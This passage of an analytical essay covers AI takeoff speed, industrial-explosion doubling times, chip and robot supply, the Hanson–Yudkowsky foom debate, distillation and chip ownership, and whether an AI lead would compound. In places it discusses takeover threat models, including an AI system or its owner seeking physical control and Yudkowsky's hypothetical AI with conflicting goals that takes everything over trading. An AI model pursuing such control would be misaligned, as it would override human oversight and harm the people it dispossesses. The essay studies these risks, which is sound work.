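METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training does not explain Anthropic's acceleration, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that it saw no obvious bottleneck for the next year. This doesn't refute McGrew, because Anthropic was still adding chips. If software accounts for half of normal AI progress, as Davidson and Houlden assume, and the other half did not speed up, then a doubling of the overall pace means software progress became roughly three times as fast. The further 2.6-fold gain that McGrew expects from full automation would make it about eight times as fast as before. Davidson and Houlden's median estimate for the initial effect of full automation is also a factor of eight.

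The two sides may therefore disagree less about the first jump than about whether progress would keep accelerating after it. To test this cleanly, a laboratory would have to automate its research and then stop adding chips, which no company is likely to do voluntarily.

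## How fast machines, energy and factories could grow

A shortage of chips or electricity permanently limits what AI can do only if nobody can expand the supply. Otherwise it delays growth, and the length of the delay depends on how fast the supply can expand. In the most extreme scenario, an industrial explosion, AI-run machines build more such machines and physical output grows faster and faster.

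### From directed workers to self-copying factories

In the Forethought podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?* (2026), Davidson and MacAskill expect such an explosion to start with AI directing human workers. In *Teleoperated Humans* (2026), Kaufman also considers this more realistic in the near future than robots. Satellite navigation already plans the route while the driver steers, and an AI system could similarly talk someone through repairing a pump. Using human workers avoids the clumsiness of robots and many legal and social limits on what AI may do. But the number of workers stays fixed, and the biology trial with beginners suggests that good instructions don't fully replace practice.

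Next, robots replace the workers. The labour supply depends on how many robots the factories can make. A shortage of people can still delay production as long as people run the mines and factories that supply the parts. Once robots can do that work too, the whole system can copy itself. Davidson and MacAskill add a speculative later phase, atomically precise manufacturing, which would build objects by placing individual atoms or molecules.

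Some argue that the case for self-reinforcing growth is stronger for physical industry than for software, partly because industry can grow without new ideas. Building a second steel mill adds as much steel output as the first did, but copying an old algorithm adds nothing.

Suppose self-copying robots and factories start with 0.1% of the world's industrial capacity. Ten doublings would multiply them by 1,024, enough to match the rest of the world. That would take ten years at one doubling a year, or two and a half years at one doubling a quarter. If the rest of the world grew by 3% a year, the slower case would take about five months longer. After five doublings, the new industry would still be only 3% as large as the old one, so rivals might not take it seriously until quite late. A starting base ten times smaller would need only 3.3 more doublings.

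### Estimates of the doubling time

The most detailed estimates come from *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. Binder starts with government tables of what about 400 American industries buy from one another, and adds how much equipment each industry needs and how fast that equipment wears out. He assumes that robots and computers do all the work but that production methods stay the same. He then finds the mix of industries that grows fastest when it reinvests everything. That mix contains far more machinery, metal and construction than today's economy.

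If each unit of capital adds 0.79 units a year, the doubling time is ln 2/0.79, or about 0.9 years. The table shows how Binder's estimate changes as he adds complications, assuming factories run day and night as they might in wartime.

| Included in the estimate | Growth rate per year | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 0.8 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 0.9 |
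| Costlier mining and energy | 0.70 | 1.0 |
| Time for construction and delivery | 0.59 | 1.2 |
| Some output goes to consumption | 0.32 | 2.2 |

The cost of robots would do little to slow growth because they would be cheap compared with the work they do. A $30,000 robot that works day and night, replacing labour worth $30 an hour, would pay for itself in about six weeks.

The energy source affects growth more than the table shows. Binder raises the cost of mining partly to allow for replacing fossil fuels, but his separate growth estimates for a fully electric economy are lower, at 0.45 a year with solar panels and batteries and 0.50 with nuclear power. These rates imply doubling times of about 1.5 and 1.4 years, before accounting for construction or consumption. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, therefore says that giving up fossil fuels would bring the doubling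 time closer to two years than one.

Better production methods, however, would speed up growth. Binder points out in *The AI Industrial Explosion* that firms chose today's methods when labour was expensive and people had to be on site. Without the buildings and equipment that exist only for human workers, his estimate of the maximum growth rate rises to 1.15 a year, which would double the economy in about seven months. If the same economy runs on today's solar panels, the rate falls to 0.48 a year and doubling takes 17 months.

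All these figures describe an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Ours makes too many consumer goods and services and too few machine tools. Binder expects that even if AI able to do all human cognitive work arrived today, total output would take several years to double. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. At first, firms would compete for machinery and builders, the prices of physical goods would rise, and factories might hire more people.

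The calculation also depends on full automation. Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder for Forethought in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* The person who shared the interview on the EA Forum commented that Binder had shown that an industrial explosion was possible but had said very little about how likely it was. I think that's right, and Binder largely concedes it when he says that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen.

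He has a reply to people who think a few tasks will always need humans. If people still have to do one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold before it runs out of workers, because those who lose their other work can move to the remaining task. But production can grow that much only if they can learn the remaining task. If it is maintaining the machines that print patterns on chips, a former lorry driver may need years of training, and a shortage of workers would appear much sooner.

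Forecasts of much shorter doubling times rely partly on examples from biology. Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for doubling every week. A reader of Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* notes that fruit flies can double their biomass every one to three days and suggests growing robots from living tissue. Fruit flies show that complicated physical things can multiply quickly, but they don't need copper wire or microchips. Binder makes a similar point about the fastest algae, which double every couple of hours but can't generate electricity or send energy over long distances.

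### How construction delays change the growth rate

A factory produces nothing until it is built. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the think tank RAND, uses construction times of 2.5 to 6.5 years for a chip factory and 1.25 to 5.5 years for a data centre. Binder's table assumes an average wait of six months for buildings, which corresponds to about a year of construction because builders pay for materials gradually. This is optimistic for chip factories.

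A simple model shows how much the delay matters. Let each unit of working plant make r units of new plant a year, and let the new plant start work after L years. The growth rate g then satisfies

g = r · e^(−gL).

With r = 0.8, close to Binder's figure, the results are as follows.

| Delay before new plant starts work | Doubling time | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 years | 9 years |
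| 1 year | 1.4 years | 14 years |
| 2.5 years | 2.0 years | 20 years |
| 6.5 years | 3.3 years | 33 years |

Even if every machine in the economy took as long to build as the slowest chip factory, output would grow by about 23% a year, far faster than any large economy grows now. Growth continues because builders start new plants before finishing earlier ones.

Cheap robot labour alone can't make an economy double every quarter. At that pace, the economy would double ten times while a factory that takes 2.5 years to build was under construction. To sustain that growth with that construction time, each unit of working plant would have to make about 2,800 units of new plant a year. Construction would also have to become much faster, or the fast-growing part of the economy would have to manage with few new chips.

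Some of the delay is physical, but much of it is political or commercial. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days. Comparable projects outside China usually take two years or more, according to the Epoch AI report *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* reports that customer demand and planning for environmental effects seem to have changed the schedules of some subsidised American chip factories. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition increasingly constrain American data centres.

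AI could help with the engineering and paperwork, but it can't by itself make a county approve a power line. Binder thinks regulation would slow an industrial explosion but not stop it, because the work would move to wherever the rules allowed it. This is plausible for robot factories, but less so for the most advanced chip production, which is harder to move because it depends on a few specialised suppliers.

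### Robots and chips today

Denain and Rivière estimate how many robots the world made in 2025 and how fast production was growing.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arm | 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Drone | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

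Growth in humanoid robots is very fast, but it starts from almost nothing. Most buyers want them for research or marketing because they can't yet do much useful work. Robotic arms, which do the most industrial work, have the slowest growth.

Precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one, would be the first part to run short. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. If every suitable reducer went into a humanoid, the world could make only about 500,000 humanoids a year. That is about 30 times 2025 production, so at the present growth rate production would reach that limit in about two and a half years. But manufacturers can make reducers without the clean rooms that chips require, and Denain and Rivière think output could rise 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand were high enough.

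Past surges in demand give some indication of how quickly industry can expand. American fighter production grew 1.25-fold a year before the country mobilised for the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year after mobilisation. Synthetic rubber took four years to grow from almost nothing into an industry, even with huge government spending.

If robots became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think the world clearly could be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider five to ten million plausible and think more than 15 million would take unusual luck. A robot that works day and night replaces about four people who each work 2,000 hours a year, so ten million robots, a year's production, could do the work of roughly 40 million people, a small share of the billions who do physical work. These figures assume that human managers run the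 expansion and that robots don't build robots, so they describe the beginning of an industrial explosion better than its later stages.

The supply of chips is growing much faster than that of robotic arms. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. That is 2.5-fold growth a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. Computing power can grow without new factories when each chip gets better or when a factory switches from other products to AI chips. Once those options run out, growth depends on new factories. The think tank CNAS (2026) reports that AI companies' leaders consistently name chip manufacturing capacity as the bottleneck, and quotes an executive at the chip designer Broadcom as saying that TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, is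 reaching its limits.

Colossus 2, the largest data centre operating in September 2026, had about 946 megawatts of computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. That is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. A company that wanted a hundred such sites would compete with countries for electricity.

### How quickly experiments return an answer

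Binder's basic estimate needs no new science, but weekly doublings or atomically precise manufacturing would require it. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suggests measuring takeoff by how many years of progress in physical technology, at the old human pace, happen in each calendar year. People who expect a fast takeoff think AI could soon produce centuries of such progress within months, weeks or even days. Cotra suspects that many people who worry little about AI expect it to speed up this progress only modestly, even if it does all the intellectual work.

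Much of this disagreement depends on how many experiments a new technology needs and how long each one takes. Quinn (2026), in *sensor-actuator bandwidth is an undertheorized crux about takeoff dynamics*, compares a programming tool, which can return detailed error messages in milliseconds, with hiring someone to order a protein from a laboratory, which takes far longer. The extreme forecasts assume that an AI system would get nanotechnology right the first time, without first going through a stage where it could succeed only by trial and error.

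If an invention takes 200 rounds of experiments, each depending on the one before, and each round takes two weeks, the work takes nearly eight years, however fast the AI thinks between rounds. If better judgement cuts the number of rounds to 20, the work takes about nine months. How many rounds judgement can replace depends on how much of the answer can be worked out from existing knowledge.

Simulation is one way to replace real-world trials. Lee (2026) describes in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* how the company Figure taught a robot to walk in a virtual world, where it collected years' worth of practice in a few hours. The real robot then walked without any adjustments. The method works less well for many other tasks, because what a robot learns in simulation often fails in reality. For similar reasons, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*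 (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, predicts faster progress in mathematics and computational biology than in particle physics or drug development.

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become but hardly at all about how difficult particular technologies are. Its main example is the Dyson sphere, a vast set of solar collectors around a star. It proposes that researchers define a technology precisely, state what they assume about the AI (such as the number of AI workers, their speed and the machines they control), and then estimate the time or resources required. The essay doesn't estimate how long a Dyson sphere would take to build. It argues that even if nobody can model a superintelligence, researchers can start with a billion AI systems as good as the best human experts, because if those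 could build the technology within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too.

The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10^26 watts and humanity uses about 1.8 × 10^13, so a Dyson sphere that captured all of the Sun's output would take about 44 doublings of our energy supply. That is 44 years at one doubling a year, or ten months at one a week. This calculation doesn't show whether anyone could keep up either pace while taking planets apart for material, which is the hard part.

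### Limits that would eventually stop growth

On Earth, growth would have to stop much sooner. Binder estimates in *The AI Industrial Explosion* that solar panels covering all the world's land would supply about 6,000 terawatts, compared with the 18 that people use now. Land therefore caps solar power on Earth at only a little more than eight doublings of current energy use, but an economy that reached the cap would have more than 300 times today's energy.

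Few materials run short before then. In Binder's design for a minimal solar power system, demand for caesium and iodine would exceed known reserves at about 100 terawatts, and demand for tin would at about 1,000. Builders could extract iodine from seawater and probably design panels without caesium. Oil would run short sooner, because building four times today's capital with current methods would use up most of what remains. An economy can switch to other energy sources, but it would grow more slowly. A shortage of one material caps growth only if there is no substitute, which has to be checked for each material.

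The laws of thermodynamics also set a minimum amount of energy for making each material. The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the minimum, so no amount of intelligence could cut the energy for making iron from ore to a tenth of what they use now. But better designs could use less metal. Today's solar panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, largely because manufacturers build them to last for decades. Binder designs a much thinner system that lasts one year and generates the energy used to make it in about ten days. After including the factories and delays, he finds that such a system could double in size in two to four weeks. It relies on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale, and he accepts that robots and chips, which have longer supply chains, could slow growth in the rest of the economy.

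The physical limits are so far above present output that they offer little protection against a concentration of power. Construction delays might offer more. If software improved enormously within a year, most of the chip factories and power stations needed to exploit it would still be unfinished. Until they were built, an AI system or its owner seeking physical control would have to get it mainly through existing machines and the people who run them.

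## Whether a decentralised world spreads the gains

Nearly all the machines, land and electricity that a new AI system would need already belong to somebody else. Many people conclude that a lead in AI would make its owner rich but would not give that owner control over everyone else. Their argument has four premises:

1. Physical resources have many owners.
2. An innovator needs those owners to cooperate.
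3. Know-how leaks to rivals.
4. Rivals can combine against anyone who gets too far ahead.

Suppose an AI company designs a much better battery. To produce it, the company has to buy lithium and hire builders, and everyone it deals with gets a share of the gain. Within a few years, other firms have taken the battery apart and learned to make their own. If the company tried to use its profits to dictate to everybody else, its suppliers and competitors could refuse to deal with it.

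The first two premises offer less protection than they seem to, because an innovator usually needs only some people to cooperate. If one farmer refuses to sell land for a factory, the company can ask the next one, and the farmer who sells has no say in what the factory makes. A thousand owners who compete for customers are easier to deal with than a single owner who can refuse. The argument therefore depends mainly on how fast know-how leaks and whether rivals would combine.

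### Hanson against Yudkowsky

The economist Robin Hanson defended a version of this argument against Yudkowsky in an exchange of blog posts in late 2008, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is their word for a sudden explosion of intelligence in one AI system. Yudkowsky expected one and wrote, in a passage quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, that it would take weeks or hours, not years.

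Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that makes tools that help improve one another. It keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could be tools of this kind. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals a working mouse, video conferencing and hypertext, the linked text used on the web. But the tools did not make the team much more productive, even at improving tools. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have saved it, because useful tools need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

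Yudkowsky thought Engelbart failed because better software helped his team only a little in making further improvements, since its members still had the same brains. An AI system that can redesign itself could use each gain to find the next one.

Hanson also listed what determines how far the best competitor gets ahead. The lead tends to be larger if quality depends on a few crucial choices, or if each win makes the next one easier. It tends to be smaller if competitors can copy one another, or if they need one another's products, since suppliers then gain from the winner's success. In a 1999 essay he quoted in the debate, he argued that futurists imagine self-sufficient colonies, factories and AI projects because they underestimate how much people already depend on each other. Isolated groups can do more than they used to, but so can groups that trade, and those are still far ahead.

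Yudkowsky replied that AI systems would have trouble trading improvements. He argued that two systems seeing an apple for the first time each form their own concept of it, so their thoughts are effectively in different languages, and that a change that improves one system's code may be useless in another's. He pointed out that nobody building an AI program in 2008 could buy ready-made knowledge to put into it. He therefore expected improvements to stay with the system that made them. Hanson answered that new technologies usually start with many incompatible designs and then converge on a few standards, after which people who start from scratch rarely beat groups that share their work.

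Hanson looks better on this point today. The leading systems have broadly similar designs and can all exchange information in English, and a company can train one model on another's answers. But Hanson also called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right architecture. He had more hope for Cyc, a project to give a computer a huge store of common-sense knowledge. Language models are built in a way quite close to what he dismissed, but their data is mostly human writing, which partly fits his claim that an AI system would need to inherit large parts of what people already know.

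In *Debating Yudkowsky*, a 2011 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson argued that for one team to take over, it would have to discover something about the design of minds so powerful that its AI could find further insights faster than all the other teams together, even though they share their results. Computer speed and memory don't count, because every team has them. Hanson thought such discoveries were rare, since most of the value of innovation comes from many small steps. A reader replied that small steps could be enough if the first AI to surpass the best human researcher took them 10 or 100 times as fast.

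A large discovery can also spread beyond the company that made it. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* that deep breakthroughs should come from groups of AI agents that think differently, rather than from a single system. This supports Hanson's view of how discovery works, but one company could own all the agents.

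### Who would share in the gains

I think Yudkowsky's second reply is stronger. Even if AI systems traded improvements freely, people could not install them in their own brains. In an economy of such systems, people would be "like a country that no one can invest in". Economists usually answer that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, but the better party will do a job itself if explaining it to a slow and unreliable partner takes more effort than the work is worth.

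People could still live well on what they own if AI systems respect their property. Hanson expected AI systems to do so because they would need property rights and courts to keep the peace among themselves, and robbing humans would threaten those institutions. Yudkowsky thought that AI systems could easily agree to leave humans out of these protections. History gives his worry some support, since European settlers in America had courts that protected their property from one another while they took land from the people already living there.

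Hanson also accepted that decentralisation could fail. He expected that people would one day run copies of human brains on computers. In *Total Tech Wars*, another Overcoming Bias post, he wrote that one group could gain enormous wealth if it made the last breakthrough needed for this after the necessary computers had become much cheaper than human workers. If the group also believed it was in a fight to the death, it might use that wealth to gain an overwhelming military advantage. He thought this was unlikely to happen by itself, since most winners in modern societies operate under law and rarely hurt others much by spending their gains. But he feared that talk of total war could help cause one.

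Yudkowsky doubted that law would restrain a system that no longer needed the law. In his exchange with Hanson, he imagined an AI whose goals conflict with ours and which values sharing and trading at 10 and taking everything at 1,000. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show that Hanson's argument depends on no owner being able to win by force, however many owners there are.

### How know-how spreads

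Know-how reaches rivals through published results, copying, staff, espionage and trade. Publication is the easiest of these to stop, because a company can choose not to write about its methods. Rivals may still learn from its product that a result is possible, which tells them where to look. Some companies go further than publishing papers and release a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone with enough chips can then run this "open-weight" model, and the company cannot take it back.

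When staff change jobs, they take their experience with them, including knowledge of what failed, which papers often leave out. *The AI Balance of Power*, by Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that China trains close to half of the world's top-tier AI researchers, while the United States attracts the most talented ones. Researchers who trained in one country and work in the other can carry methods between the two. A company can slow this by telling each employee only part of what it knows, but then its teams learn less from one another.

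A thief with access to a model's weights can copy them like any other file. However, states may keep secrets better than companies do. One reader made this point in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, a LessWrong discussion, noting that four years passed between the first American and Soviet nuclear tests. The reader accepted that software is easier to steal than a bomb, but thought even a four-year delay would be very long for AI.

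Trade spreads the benefits of a technology faster than the ability to make it. Cunningham (2025), in *A Knowledge-Sharing Model of LLMs*, treats chatbots as a way to share knowledge that is already public. If people earn different wages because they know different things, the model predicts that chatbots will narrow those differences, raise average consumption and lower the wages of the highest paid. But people who get answers from a chatbot don't learn how to build one, so the company that runs it can still raise the price or cut them off.

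### Knowledge that nobody can write down

Some know-how rarely spreads beyond the companies that have it. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors for the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. According to Noah Smith's essay in Asia Times, if one of these mirrors were the size of Germany, its biggest bump would be a millimetre high. Smith says that nobody knows how Zeiss does it, including the people at Zeiss. Each employee has a different set of small tricks and may not even notice using them. A spy would find no blueprint to steal, and a rival that hired a few of the employees would get only a few of the tricks. Smith also gives the example of Chinese rare-earth refiners, who have spent four decades learning to separate these metals cheaply.

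Smith thinks AI could make such knowledge much easier to reproduce. An American refiner could give its workers smart glasses and gloves that record what they do, and put sensors throughout the plant. AI would look for patterns in the recordings and suggest small changes to the process. Many would fail, but the plant would keep the ones that worked and try again. AI would need to handle much more data than people can, but it wouldn't have to be cleverer than they are.

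Smith presents this as something a refiner could do, not something one has already done. The American refiner would be recording its own workers, not the Chinese ones, so it would be rediscovering the Chinese refiners' knowledge faster rather than copying it. It would still have to wait for the results of each trial. Smith expects the same method to speed up progress among the leaders too, so followers would catch up only if they gained more from it than the leaders did.

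If Smith is right about Zeiss, AI models leak more easily than the skill needed to build the equipment that makes their chips. A rival can copy a model because it is a file, and can learn a good deal just by asking it questions, but can't download the skill of a mirror factory.

### Getting people to carry out a plan

In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama disputes a suggestion by an engineer at a leading AI firm that AI would soon be able to provide clean drinking water to struggling cities. He replies that engineers already know what a good water system looks like. Poor cities go without one because residents don't want higher bills, workers at the water authority fear for their jobs, shop owners don't want the street dug up, and the finance minister has other priorities. In many places, armed gangs buy water where it is cheap and resell it at extortionate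 prices. Fukuyama writes that a superintelligent machine might understand these obstacles but would have no way of overcoming them.

That is too strong, since many cities have built good water systems despite such opposition. A better planner might find a cheaper route for the pipes or a way to compensate the workers, and could explain the plan to each resident. But Fukuyama is right that some opponents understand the plan and oppose it because they would lose by it. Better engineering would not persuade a gang that profits from the water shortage.

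*AI Can't Beat Stupid*, Adam Elkus's 2023 essay in The New Atlantis, makes a similar argument about anyone who has to work through other people. Before invading Ukraine, Vladimir Putin relied on informants, spies and officers who told their superiors what they wanted to hear, so his power did not get him accurate information. Elkus also mentions Uber and Lyft drivers who worked together to trick the companies' software into raising prices. People may also cheat an AI system that gives them orders.

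An AI system that could read the original reports might be harder to mislead than a president who hears only summaries. Elkus accepts that his objections don't decisively refute the takeover scenarios. The objections are better evidence that it is difficult to exert control through unwilling people than that it is impossible.

The water gangs also show a risk of decentralisation. They may be no cleverer than the city's engineers, but they control something everybody needs and are willing to use violence. Resistance from many independent people can stop a good plan as well as a bad one, and it does not always leave power widely shared.

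### How far behind the followers are

There is hardly any gap between the top AI models. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reports that the strongest public models from Anthropic and OpenAI roughly tie on its index of capabilities. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, are some months behind the strongest public models. If know-how leaked slowly, we would expect a large gap between the best models and the rest. The small gaps are therefore good evidence that know-how leaks, although rivals may also have discovered many of the same methods independently.

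The comparison covers only publicly available models. The leading laboratories have stronger unreleased models, so the gap between a follower and the best existing model is larger than the comparison shows.

Chinese companies may be catching up partly through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A company sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. It doesn't need to see the stronger model's code or weights. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an industrial scale, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing models.

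Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026). An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If it is the main reason, American companies could widen the gap considerably by making their models harder to query in bulk, but this would help much less if it is only one of several.

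A laboratory could close this channel entirely by keeping its best model to itself, but it would lose the income from selling access, which helps pay for chips. Hanson's point about dependence applies here, since a company that has to sell to its customers also has to show its rivals what it can do. A laboratory with a rich enough owner or government behind it could afford to stop selling access.

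The value of a few months' lead depends on how fast AI is improving. At an ordinary pace, a follower six months behind has almost the same technology as the leader. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, quoted in Hanson's Overcoming Bias post, the first state to run researchers on computers is only one day ahead, but soon runs them at 100,000 times human speed, so they do more than 270 years of thinking in a day. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that after a slow takeoff, ordinary political and economic competition would mostly determine the outcome, and nobody would be in control. The evidence that followers are months behind is therefore reassuring only if takeoff is slow enough.

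### Who owns the chips

Yudkowsky mentioned during the 2008 debate that any number of people can use a good design at once, unless patents prevent it, but an AI system that takes over computers can defend them against other systems. Economists call goods like chips rival, because one person's use leaves less for others. A competing laboratory can learn your method without taking it from you, but it can't run its AI on your chips.

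Ownership of chips is much more concentrated than knowledge of how to use them. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google has the most. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that Google holds about 25% of all the computing power sold since 2022, and that around three-quarters of that comes from chips it designed itself. The other four rely mostly on Nvidia.

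The same five companies had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending by late October 2026, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026). The total includes data centres, equipment, energy, leases of up to 30 years and some unrelated items. Even if a newcomer can copy a model cheaply, it can't match this spending.

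The companies that own the chips often rent them to others. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest, mainly from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. The table shows estimates from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) of the computing power five developers used, measured in the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips.

| Developer | Chips used, December 2025 | 90% range |
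|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The largest user had less than three times as much computing power as the fifth largest, so none of the five was close to having more than the other four combined. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI computing power at that time, and that all five developers together probably used less than half.

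These companies also depend on each other, much as Hanson would expect. SpaceX rents some of its data centres to Anthropic and Google, whose AI models compete with its own. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, some data centres belong partly to outside investors, and companies may use them as security for loans. Such ties spread the income from AI, but they don't give everyone equal bargaining power. A data centre owner that stopped renting to a laboratory would lose a customer, while the laboratory might be unable to run its models.

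The concentration is even greater between countries. Segal reports that in May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's capacity in clusters of AI chips, and China about 15%. If both had the same AI model, American companies could run five times as many copies. In the earlier formula for software progress, with λ = 0.6, five times the research effort makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. This assumes that all the American companies work as one team, but in practice they compete and repeat a good deal of each other's work.

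These figures may understate China's share because Epoch AI's estimates of chip ownership leave out chips smuggled into the country. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the US Senate on 3 December 2026 that he now believes smuggling takes place (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*). But smuggling physical goods is slower and harder than copying a file. The gap is larger still for countries other than the United States and China. Segal thinks those countries may never catch up if the best AI continues to need enormous amounts of capital and energy and also speeds up its own development.

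Knowledge can therefore spread quickly while power becomes more concentrated. As more companies learn to build good models, the models become cheaper and the shortage of chips matters more. As in the production models, more of the gains then go to the owners of the scarce input. Unlike farmland, which is spread among millions of farmers, advanced chips are controlled by a handful of companies and the governments that can give them orders, so a shortage of chips concentrates power.

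Rivals could still combine against a leader. Google has the largest share of computing power, but the other owners together have about three times as much. To use this advantage, they would have to notice the danger in time and agree on what to do, although each would prefer to leave the effort to the others. The leader could also offer some of them a separate deal.

A government could make the largest chip owners cooperate. The top five are all American, so one government has legal authority over the owners of most of the world's AI computing power. It has already put pressure on a laboratory. Segal describes how the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, while American forces were still using Anthropic's model in Iran. A government that brought the chip owners together could probably stop a reckless laboratory, but it would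 then control the computing power that everyone else needs.

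## Whether a lead would compound

Rivals can combine against a leader only while together they have more chips, factories and energy than it does. If its lead kept growing, the leader could eventually have more than all of them combined, without attacking anyone. A lead compounds if being ahead helps the leader pull away faster, but it fades if being behind makes it easier to catch up.

Three recent models address whether a lead would compound for countries, rival blocs and firms. They rely on different kinds of feedback, so a fact that rules out one may not rule out the others.

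### A country that grows faster because it is bigger

Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) asks whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce more than 99% of the world's output. That country might then have a decisive strategic advantage without having invaded anyone or broken any international norm.

Davidson's argument assumes that AI and robots can do all mental and manual work. Today a country can't quickly turn higher income into more workers. With full automation, it could do so by buying chips and robots, and growth would speed up as the economy got larger. Davidson calls this superexponential growth. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much.

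He illustrates the idea with the formula

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k·Y₀·t),

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is the number of years and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k × Y, so an economy that is twice as large grows twice as fast. The table shows two countries that start at 2 and 1, don't trade and don't copy each other, with k = 0.01.

| Years | Larger country | Smaller country | Larger country's share |
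|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 20 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 73% |
| 40 | 10 | 1.7 | 86% |
| 49 | 100 | 2 | 98% |

If both had grown at the same steady rate, the larger country's share would have stayed at 67%. Under the formula, the larger country's output becomes infinite in year 50, so real growth would have to slow before then.

Both countries follow the same curve, with the smaller one always 50 years behind. The lead in years never changes, but as growth speeds up, the ratio between the two economies increases. Davidson gives a more realistic example, in which one economy is 50% larger than another and both grow at today's 3% a year. The larger one is about 14 years ahead. If output comes to double every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, and the leader is 128 times as large. Binder's estimates for an automated economy, with doubling times of one to two years, would be fast enough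 to produce a gap of this size.

Trade weakens the argument because countries that trade grow as one economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If the other countries traded among themselves but not with the United States, their combined output would start at 3 in the formula and U.S. output at 1. After 30 years, theirs would have reached 30 and that of the United States 1.4. A leader therefore needs more than half of the world's output before it can stop trading with the rest without growing more slowly than they do.

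Davidson thinks the United States could reach a majority of world output. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States 73% of the total. The comparison gives little reason to expect such a rise, though. A bloc could also start with a majority. On Davidson's rounded figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce 50.5% of world output, but the bloc would lose its majority if Australia left and nobody replaced it.

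No country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on specialised firms in many countries, and a leader that stopped trading would have to build that capacity itself. Davidson imagines that a sudden break cuts everyone's output to a third. An economy that doubles every year would recover in about 19 months, and one that doubles every week in 11 days, so a leader might accept the loss. It could also separate gradually, or threaten to leave to get better terms.

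This reply works only if the break cuts both sides' output by about the same proportion. Suppose the leader has 60% of world output. If everyone's output falls to a third, it still has 60%. If the leader's output falls to a third but the others lose only half of theirs, each side has half of what remains, and the leader has lost its majority. A country that leads in AI but buys its chip-making machines abroad could easily lose a larger share of its output than its partners do.

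### How copying could stop it

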